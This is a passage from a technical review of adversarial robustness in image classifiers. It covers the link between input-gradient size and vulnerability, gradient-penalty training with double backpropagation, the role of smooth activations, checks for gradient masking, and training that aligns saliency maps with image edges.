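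| Swin-L, standard | 86.1% | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

The adversarially trained models have gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than their standard counterparts. Among the adversarially trained models, the norms decrease as robustness increases, as expected. But three models are too few to establish a ranking, and their accuracy without an attack also increases with robustness. The standard models' norms differ by up to 60%, although AutoAttack fools all three on every image.

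The norm also seems to distinguish vulnerable images within a single model. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, it averages 11 on images where PGD fails and 76 where PGD succeeds. However, the second group contains every image the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong. The model is wrong on 23.14% of images without an attack and 40.75% after PGD, so more than half of the group was already misclassified. Loss gradients tend to be large on such images, because the loss is steep where the model gives the true class a low probability. Some of the gap between 11 and 76 therefore comes from ordinary mistakes, but how much can't be determined from the averages.

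The standard ResNet-50 has misleading gradients on a few images, even though nobody tampered with it. PGD failed on 25 images (0.25%), and their mean gradient norm was only 0.03. AutoAttack fooled the model on all 25, although their gradients would make them look like the safest images in the comparison. The model's confidence in its predictions was probably so high that the loss was almost flat.

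Robust and fragile models are also sensitive in different parts of the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edge strength at each pixel by squaring and adding the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. For each image, they correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of sensitivity. The average correlation was −0.45 for a standard Swin-B and +0.56 for one they had trained adversarially. The standard model was thus most sensitive in flat areas, such as a clear sky or a plain wall, and the robust one along outlines. The standard deviation across images was only about 0.15, so a single map would nearly always show which of the two models produced it.

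These figures come from maps of a single logit. Maps of the loss gradient gave almost the same averages, −0.44 and +0.57.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues covered more of the range between standard and strongly robust models by training many CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, using several training methods at different strengths. They plotted each network's vulnerability, the share of images whose label an attack could change, against its average gradient norm. The points fell almost on a single curve regardless of training method, so the norm alone nearly determined the vulnerability.

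The conditions favoured a close relation. All the networks had the same layout and the same task, and the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The first-order formula is most accurate for such small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images, where they became much larger. Measuring gradients on the training data would therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

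### Why robust models have recognisable gradients

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues described what they called an "unexpected benefit" of adversarial training. Structures from the photograph reappear in the sensitivity map of an adversarially trained model, while the map of a standard model looks like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained this with a linear classifier that has a score w·x and picks a class by the sign of the score. Under an ℓ2 budget, the smallest change that flips the decision has length

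$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the gradient, so the classifier is most robust when its sensitivity map points in the same direction as the image, or in exactly the opposite direction. Take an image with two pixels, (3, 4), which has length 5. If the weights are (3, 4), an attacker has to move the image by the full 5 units. With weights of (4, −2) the classifier picks the same class, but a move of 0.9 is enough to change its answer.

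Etmann and colleagues call the quantity |x·∇f| / ‖∇f‖ the alignment between image and map. In a linear model without a constant term, alignment and robustness are the same number. The same holds approximately for networks with rectifier units and no constant terms, because doubling the brightness of the image doubles every score. For these networks, the gradient is taken of the difference between the top logit and its closest rival. Real networks have constant terms, which can make the two numbers differ.

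Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST digit classifiers and seven ImageNet classifiers with gradient penalties of different strengths, then compared each model's robustness with the alignment between its saliency maps and the input images. On ImageNet, models with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off.

For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. On both datasets, the gap between the top two logits, divided by the gradient norm of their difference, closely tracked how far a strong attack had to move an image. Alignment also has the drawback that it changes if someone shifts the scale used to record the pixels.

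Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that does not require the model to be nearly linear. Natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A small change along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, while a change that leads off it adds something like static. Suppose u is weak random noise with variance σ² in each pixel. A model's output f then changes by about ∇f·u, and the mean square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise keeps only its off-manifold part, the mean square is σ²‖∇_off f‖², where ∇_off f is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. As the noise shrinks,

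$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\to\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

A model that hardly responds to random noise has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the image manifold, so the gradient looks like part of an image.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training tends to produce models that are insensitive to changes off the image manifold, such as static. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, such as those that turn a cat into a dog, but it can fit the training images without responding to changes off the manifold. A penalty on the whole gradient therefore removes the off-manifold part first. They support this argument with experiments but do not present it as a proof.

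The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, and estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. Stronger robust training steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity but hardly changed sensitivity along the manifold. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

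Srinivas and colleagues also measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients point towards more typical images. The similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate level, then fell. A poor-looking map can therefore come from a model with too little or too much robust training, so a map's appearance cannot be used to rank models by robustness.

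### Whether gradients mark the features that matter

A gradient map can contain recognisable shapes and still highlight the wrong ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by retraining. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of a model's gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels (for example, the top 10%) and one with only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. The difference is positive if large gradients mark useful pixels.

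For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for telling classes apart than those with the largest whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. The gradients of simpler standard networks ranked pixels better on photographs of house numbers, but no better than random on pictures of clothing. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful on all four datasets, and larger training budgets widened the gap.

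Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pixels matter, since this is not known for certain in photographs. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square pattern unrelated to the class. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

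The proposed cause is "feature leakage", in which the gradient on one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting with an extremely wide network with one hidden layer. In this setting, the gradient is equally large in every block that could hold the signal, and zero in blocks that never do.

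Shah and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of the gradient. It is a failure when the gradient is used to explain the network's decision, but the gradient is still accurate as a sensitivity map. The square pattern contributes nothing to the current answer, yet a small change there would still move the score, so an attacker can exploit that block. In the robust networks, an attacker gains much less from changing it. This may be one reason why cleaner maps and higher robustness occur together.

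### Human-likeness, sensitivity and perceptual manifolds

If robust models have gradients that look right to people, models that resemble human vision in other ways might also be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 image classifiers in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took each model's scores on 106 benchmarks, then ran AutoAttack on the model with very small budgets, up to 1/255. Some of the benchmarks compare models with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains, some compare them with human behaviour, and the rest, the engineering benchmarks, test how well they cope with distorted or unusual images.

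The average scores were weak predictors of robust accuracy. The neural average explained at most 13% of its variation, the behavioural average 7.1% and the engineering average 27%. The behavioural relation was statistically significant only at the smallest budget, and many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the larger budgets. Some single benchmarks predicted it much better, especially those that test whether a model recognises objects by shape or by texture. But with 318 correlations, from 106 benchmarks at three budgets, the highest will look stronger than they are.

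Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a clearer relation with a measure that depends on where a model's gradients lead. They define a model's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the model puts in the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient uphill until the model is confident enough. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples spread out in:

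$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction, d is 1. If it is equal in all directions, d is the total number of pixel values.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set of images it confidently assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas the real images of a class had a dimension of about 10. Almost any noise pattern is therefore close to an image that the network would confidently classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust network. Salvatore and colleagues show this trend in plots, without a correlation coefficient, and found the same trend on ImageNet.

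The samples became recognisable much later than the models became robust. They still looked like noise in all ten classes for a network with 43% robust accuracy, but horses, dogs and deer were recognisable at 71%.

The confidence threshold complicates the comparison. Standard networks often give correct answers with at least 95% confidence, while robust ones typically have 60% to 70% confidence in theirs. Robust networks therefore have more difficulty reaching a fixed threshold of 90%, which may make their manifolds look smaller. Dividing all of a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would also shrink the manifold without changing any decision. Salvatore and colleagues argue that low dimension is probably a precondition for robustness, but part of the trend may come from differences in confidence.

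Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, studied sensitivity in the final layer, which turns a network's internal features into class scores. The usual final layer reacts more strongly to changes in the features than one that scores each class by how far the features are from a typical example of that class. Wang gave a partly distance-based final layer to eleven published robust models (four for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet and three for CIFAR-100), and their robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. This supports a link between sensitivity and vulnerability, but the study only compares models before and after changing one component, and does not report whether sensitivity correlates with vulnerability across models.

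### Other explanations for the correlation

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ask whether small, edge-shaped gradients make a model robust or are a by-product of whatever does. All the robust models in their table had adversarial training, which could have changed the gradients and the robustness independently, so adding more models of the same kind would not answer the question. That would require an experiment that changes the gradients directly and then measures robust accuracy.

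A correlation among ordinary models is also weak evidence about a model whose developer has masked its gradients, by accident or on purpose. If someone multiplied a fragile model's logits and then added the same well-chosen function to all of them, the model would look robust by both its gradient size and the edge correlation of its logit map.

Two recent comparisons leave out the kind of model that an evaluator relying on gradients would be most likely to misjudge. Hoak and colleagues dropped seven networks with a first stage modelled on the brain's visual cortex because AutoAttack would not run on them "due to gradient alteration or masking". Earlier work had reported that these networks were unusually robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that was an overestimate. Salvatore and colleagues avoided models with masked gradients because sampling from them would have taken far more computation.

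## Training experiments that shrink the input gradient

Small input gradients may make a model robust or merely accompany robustness. To find out which, researchers can add a gradient penalty to the loss, train on unaltered images, and then attack the model. Early results were disappointing, but in 2024 a network trained this way came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet.

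### The penalty and its second backward pass

Against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, the first-order formula suggests penalising the dual norm of the loss gradient:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1\Big].$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce it, the optimiser has to know how each weight affects the input gradient g = ∇ₓL. The software therefore runs backward through the network once to compute g, treats that whole calculation as part of the network, and runs backward through it again:

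$$\nabla_\theta\|g\|_1=\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i}.$$

This procedure is called double backpropagation. It involves second derivatives, but the second pass computes their weighted sum directly, without storing the full matrix.

If λ = ε, training with the penalty is the same to first order as adversarial training with one-step attacks, because such an attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. The two methods differ when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 + 2t + 300t², where t is the distance moved. With ε = 0.03, one-step training minimises the loss at the attacked image, which is 0.43. The penalised loss is only 0.16, because it includes the slope at the original image but not the 0.27 from curvature.

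Many versions square the norm instead. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared form from an attacker who may move the input any distance r, but whose gain is reduced by r²/(2δ). If the loss is nearly linear, the attacker's net gain is about r‖g‖\* − r²/(2δ), where ‖g‖\* is the dual norm of the gradient. The best distance is r = δ‖g‖\*, which yields δ‖g‖\*²/2. Squaring concentrates the penalty on images where the loss is steep. Halving a gradient norm of 10 reduces the penalty 100 times as much as halving a norm of 1, compared with 10 times under the plain norm.

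### Early tests on digits and letters

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced double backpropagation in the early 1990s to help networks generalise to new data. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested it as a defence, penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). For comparison, they also trained undefended networks, networks with one-step adversarial training at ε = 0.3, and networks with defensive distillation, which learn from the softened probabilities of an earlier network.

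They attacked each network with FGSM and tested the resulting images on all the others. The networks trained with the gradient penalty generally resisted other networks' adversarial examples best when ε was large. Adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better for ε up to 0.3, the value used in their training. On SVHN, combining the two defences worked better than either alone.

An attacker who used the penalised network's own gradients could still fool it, and Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that such networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". The images that fooled it also fooled every other network. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ based on accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, while requiring accuracy on ordinary images to stay at 97% or more of its usual level. This favoured the penalty on the kind of attack where it did best, and transferred one-step attacks are weak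 by later standards.

The distilled networks clearly showed gradient masking. On MNIST and notMNIST, their loss gradients were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM left the images unchanged. Adversarial examples from other networks still fooled them easily.

Stronger attacks on the penalised networks often produced images that looked like the wrong label. If a person also reads an altered 0 as a 6, it is hard to call the network's answer a mistake. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore showed 11 people 30 altered images each, all of which had fooled their target networks. The MNIST attack used a sensitivity map to choose a few pixels at a time, while the SVHN attack took repeated gradient steps towards a target label. Participants were not shown the original label and named the two most plausible labels for each image, or none.

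| Images and measure | Undefended network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: people chose the target label first | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: people chose the target label first | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant listed the target label or found no label plausible. The penalised networks did best on every measure, but their advantage over undefended networks in reasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN. With so few participants, this evidence is suggestive at most. The study also left out adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether the penalty makes errors more human-like than adversarial training does. The penalised networks' mistakes may have seemed more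 reasonable simply because the attacks had to change the images more to fool them.

### Scaling the penalty to ImageNet

The penalty made each training step slightly more than twice as long in these small networks, and Finlay and Oberman found that double backpropagation did not scale to large ones. They estimated the gradient norm from two values of the loss instead:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

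Here d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the gradient, and h is 0.01. The software computes d once and treats it as a constant, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Since x + hd is the image after a tiny one-step attack, the method lies partway between a pure penalty and adversarial training. It also discourages some curvature, because the estimate includes any bending of the loss within distance h.

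On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, one of which needs no gradients, and kept the most successful attack on each image. The penalty here used the squared ℓ1 norm with λ = 1.

| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
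| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |

They call the penalty competitive and put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. That fits the comparison with the network trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points at the larger budget, though it loses 7 points of ordinary accuracy.

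They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the squared ℓ2 norm penalty in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for standard training. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. Even on this lenient measure, robust accuracy rose only from 10% to 47% for perturbations of size 2/255, and from 1% to 4% for 8/255. The penalty did better against the ℓ2 attacks it was designed for, raising the average distance needed to fool the network from 0.55 to 1.75. Adversarial training on ImageNet would have taken too long, so they had no adversarially trained network for comparison.

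Most researchers still considered the penalty weaker than adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman wrote that earlier penalties had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and several other defences based on small gradients had turned out to rely on masking. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed their own gradient-based method in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, but still described adversarial training as the best defence available and criticised input-gradient penalties as slow.

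### The 2024 reversal

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to the plain ℓ1 penalty with double backpropagation and applied it to a Swin-B transformer. Their training loss was

$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac{4}{255},\quad \sigma=0.225 .$$

The software divides pixel values by σ before they enter the network, so ε/σ is the attacker's perturbation limit on the scale of the network's inputs. One-step training would correspond to equal weights on the ordinary loss and the penalty, but here the penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the ordinary loss.

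They started from a network with standard ImageNet training and trained it for another 100 epochs, or passes through the data, without attacking any training images. For comparison, they gave the same starting network adversarial training with three PGD steps at ε = 4/255. AutoAttack produced these results:

| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
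|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. Adversarial training with three attack steps needs eight passes through the network per batch, because each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update. Training with the penalty needs five passes, and standard training needs two.

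This is much stronger evidence that small gradients help make a model robust than the earlier correlations were. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed the gradients on ordinary images, and robust accuracy rose from zero to more than half. The penalty may have changed other properties of the network, but none of the improvement came from training on attacked images.

Although the penalty is equivalent to one-step adversarial training to first order, it also avoided catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the one-step attack it trains on but loses its robustness to stronger attacks. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer with one-step attacks from random starting points, it had 52% accuracy against FGSM at epoch 57 but under 10% against PGD with 100 steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same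 problem on CIFAR-10, where plain one-step training at ε = 8/255 gave 85% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack. The likely reason is that a network can learn to make its loss low exactly where the single step lands and high elsewhere. The penalty measures the slope at the original image, so the network has no fixed landing point to exploit. But newer one-step methods can also avoid the collapse, and two of them reached about 42% in the same CIFAR-10 test.

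### Why smooth activations matter

Much of the difference from earlier work came from the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. Older image networks mostly use ReLU, max(0, z), which has a sharp corner at zero. Swin transformers use GELU, which has a similar shape but is smooth.

To isolate the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which are both smooth. The swap reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version for a fair comparison. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the penalty or adversarial training.

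| Activation | Penalty: accuracy with no attack | Penalty: robust accuracy at 4/255 | Adversarial: accuracy with no attack | Adversarial: robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and only 1 under adversarial training.

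A single neuron shows why the corner is a problem. Suppose the loss is 10·max(0, x − 1.01) and the training input is x = 1. The neuron is off, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Small weight changes leave them at zero, so the penalty doesn't push the optimiser to move the corner away. Yet an attacker with ε = 0.05 can raise the loss by 0.4 by moving x past the corner. If GELU replaces the ReLU, the slope at x = 1 is about 4.9 and depends on where the bend lies, so the optimiser can reduce the penalty by moving the bend away.

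In a deep ReLU network, the optimiser can still shrink the weights of neurons that are on. But each update also switches some neurons on or off, which makes the input gradient jump by amounts that the second backward pass doesn't account for. Adversarial training suffers less because it uses the loss at the attacked image, and the loss has no jumps. Gradient penalties can still help ReLU networks, as Finlay and Oberman's gained some robustness from them. In the ResNet-50 experiment, though, ReLU failed at the penalty strength needed to match adversarial training.

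Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a very low learning rate at the start. Otherwise training collapsed even in smooth networks, because the gradient norm changes drastically in the first updates. They also raised the penalty gradually to full strength over five epochs. Earlier researchers may have missed the method's potential because they used other settings. Tuning is also a problem for related methods. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that its regulariser needed more fine-tuning than standard training, and that ordinary Adam settings lowered test accuracy on MNIST by 1–2%.

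How smooth an activation should be is less clear. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied families of activations with adjustable bends, including

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}} .$$

The largest second derivative of this function is α/2, which measures how sharply it bends. With α = 1 it is SiLU, also called Swish, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. Yu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several kinds of adversarial training, and robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The best activations were therefore smooth but bent much more sharply than GELU, whose largest second derivative is 0.8. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 51.4% with ReLU, 51.7% with GELU, 48.1% with Swish and 54.8% with the best adjustable version.

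These figures come from single training runs, so the small difference between ReLU and GELU means little. Swish scored below ReLU here but above it in the ResNet-50 experiment, which suggests that the best activation also depends on the network and the training method. Yu and colleagues did not test gradient penalties, and their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. A gradient penalty needs the activation to bend gradually enough for the second backward pass to be informative, so its best range could be different.

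### Checks for gradient masking

Training a network to have small loss gradients could easily produce gradient masking, because the network can shrink these gradients on correctly classified images just by becoming extremely confident. The training recipe may have discouraged this through label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100% and so penalizes extreme confidence.

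Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalised Swin-B, and none of them pointed to masking:

- AutoAttack, which includes an attack without gradients, left 51.6% robust accuracy, close to the 54% left by PGD with 100 steps. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more images, and adding attacks with other loss functions on 0.08% more.
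- Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised one with 63.6% accuracy. They were less effective than PGD on its own gradients, whereas transferred examples often work better against a network with masked gradients.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the attacker's budget grew. A network that still resisted unlimited changes would indicate a broken attack.

### Where the penalty falls short

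The gradient penalty falls further behind adversarial training as the attacker's budget grows, trailing by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The first two gaps might have been larger if adversarial training had used those smaller budgets. Under PGD with 100 steps, the gap kept widening at larger budgets but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255.

Gradients on clean images barely reflect this 4.5-point difference in robustness. The mean ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 for both robust networks, against 28.7 for the standard one, and the robust networks' sensitivity maps follow image edges equally closely. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images step by step towards their attacked versions, the penalised network's gradient and curvature rose faster than the other robust network's. In random neighbourhoods of clean images, its loss also departed from a straight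 line by about twice as much on average. Comparing the two networks' heatmaps on clean images therefore gives no good reason to prefer the more robust one.

Penalising the gradient during training also makes it less useful for diagnosis. Misclassified images nearly always have large gradients in the adversarially trained network, but many have small ones in the penalised network, so a small gradient there is weaker evidence that a prediction is right.

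A stronger penalty narrows the gap but lowers ordinary accuracy, measured without an attack. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, and reducing the weight of the ordinary loss to match, increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points, to roughly 76%. At that setting, the penalised network is behind adversarial training on both measures. Even the milder penalty lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 6 points compared with standard training, and takes about two and a half times as long per batch.

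On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a small ResNet with the penalty and got 39.6% robust accuracy and 77.7% accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training gave 42.1% and 69.8%. But their adversarially trained network was a weak baseline for judging the penalty's apparent advantage on unaltered images. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network of the same design, trained with a fast one-step method, at 83.3% without an attack and 43.2% under AutoAttack, both higher than the penalised network's scores.

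In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy without an attack. A plain gradient penalty was far behind. It was not listed, but its 39.6% robust accuracy would have placed 87th. A related method that penalises curvature had 38.5%. Another, which encourages the loss to be nearly linear around each image, reached 52.8%, but it is less simple than the gradient penalty because it searches for the worst nearby point during training.

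Much of the leading models' advantage comes from their size and training data. The top model is a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, and a small ResNet like the penalised one reached 58.5% with adversarial training and 100 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that adversarial training of a giant vision transformer on web-scale data substantially beat the previous robustness records. A fair test of the penalty would use the same data and network, and cutting computation by more than a third would matter a great deal at that scale.

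## Training experiments that shape the heatmap

A gradient penalty shrinks the input gradient regardless of which pixels it falls on. But the sensitivity maps of robust models also have a recognisable shape, and several groups have tried to train for that shape instead. They choose a target, such as the edges in the image or a heatmap from another network, and add a loss term that decreases as the model's own map becomes more like the target.

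To first order, changing only the heatmap's shape shouldn't make a model more robust. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the loss gradient, whether the large entries of g lie on a dog or on the sky behind it. A sensible heatmap makes a model more robust only if something else changes too, such as the gradient shrinking, the gap between the top two logits widening, or the gradient varying less across nearby inputs.

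Training the direction of the gradient can shrink it as a side effect. If t is the target map and θ is the angle between t and the gradient g, then

$$\|g\|_2=\frac{t\cdot g}{\|t\|_2\,\cos\theta}.$$

The numerator measures how fast the output changes when someone adds a little of the target pattern to the image. Suppose the target is the image itself, so adding it brightens the picture. Photographs vary a lot in brightness, so a useful classifier can't react to it strongly. Say t·g is 2 and ‖t‖₂ is 20. If the map looks like noise and the cosine is 0.01, the gradient has length 10. If training raises the cosine to 0.9 and the response to brightness stays the same, the length falls to 0.11. An experiment on gradient direction needs to report gradient sizes too, or nobody can tell whether direction or size made the difference.

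### Edges as the target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the edges of each image as the target. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a high value of

$$\cos\!\Big(\nabla_x z_t,\;\; |g_u * x|^2+|g_v * x|^2\Big).$$

The first argument of the cosine is the gradient of the logit of class t. The software draws t at random, favouring classes to which the model assigns high probability. The second argument is the edge map. The filters g_u and g_v pick out horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and ∗ stands for sliding a filter across the image. Because a cosine does not depend on the length of its arguments, the term does not directly constrain the size of the gradient.

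A Swin-B was trained on unaltered ImageNet images for 128 epochs and tested with AutoAttack at 4/255. The last two columns give the correlation between edge strength and gradient size.

| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy | Edge correlation, logit gradient | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 | +0.39 |
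| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | +0.56 | +0.57 |

Edge alignment reached more than 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on any attacked images. This is the strongest experimental evidence for shaping the heatmap, because the network was tested with AutoAttack on a large dataset. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity "directly causes robustness". However, they report gradient norms in the appendix for the other three networks but not for the edge-trained one, so the gain may have come through smaller gradients.

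The edge-trained network has the most edge-like logit maps in the table, yet it is the least robust of the three defended networks. Its loss gradient follows edges much less closely than its logit gradients do, whereas in the other networks the two correlations are nearly equal. One possible reason is a flaw in logit maps that Srinivas and Fleuret identified. Adding the same function to every logit changes all the logit maps but not the loss. Training may have met part of the edge target through such a shared function, which offers no protection. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) cites earlier work that deliberately used this kind of freedom to train models that give persuasive but misleading heatmaps for the true class without losing accuracy.

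Two other versions of the edge term failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the loss gradient with the edges, the cosine was still zero after 27 epochs. When they used the absolute values of the logit gradient, the maps looked like edges, but the model did not become robust because the gradient changed sign rapidly from pixel to pixel.

The sign flips probably removed the need for training to shrink the gradient. Suppose the gradient is +5 at each of 100 neighbouring pixels. Brightening the patch by 0.1 then shifts the logit by 50, which would ruin the model's answers on ordinary photographs, so training has to reduce the gradient. If the values alternate between +5 and −5, the same brightening leaves the logit unchanged and the gradient can stay large. An attacker who chooses the sign of each pixel's 0.1 change separately can still shift the logit by 50.

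In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) instead aligned the gradient for each class with images representative of that class, which they took from real photographs and generative models. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, this improved robustness on small datasets but helped only slightly on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Edge alignment worked much better on the full ImageNet. Edges may be an easier target because they come from the image itself, while a representative image of a dog rarely lines up with the dog in the input image.

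### Separating direction from size

Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, gave direction and size separate terms, in a method they call Interpretation Regularization:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;-\;\lambda_d\cos\!\big(\nabla_x z_y,\,I(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda_m\|\nabla_x z_y\|_2 .$$

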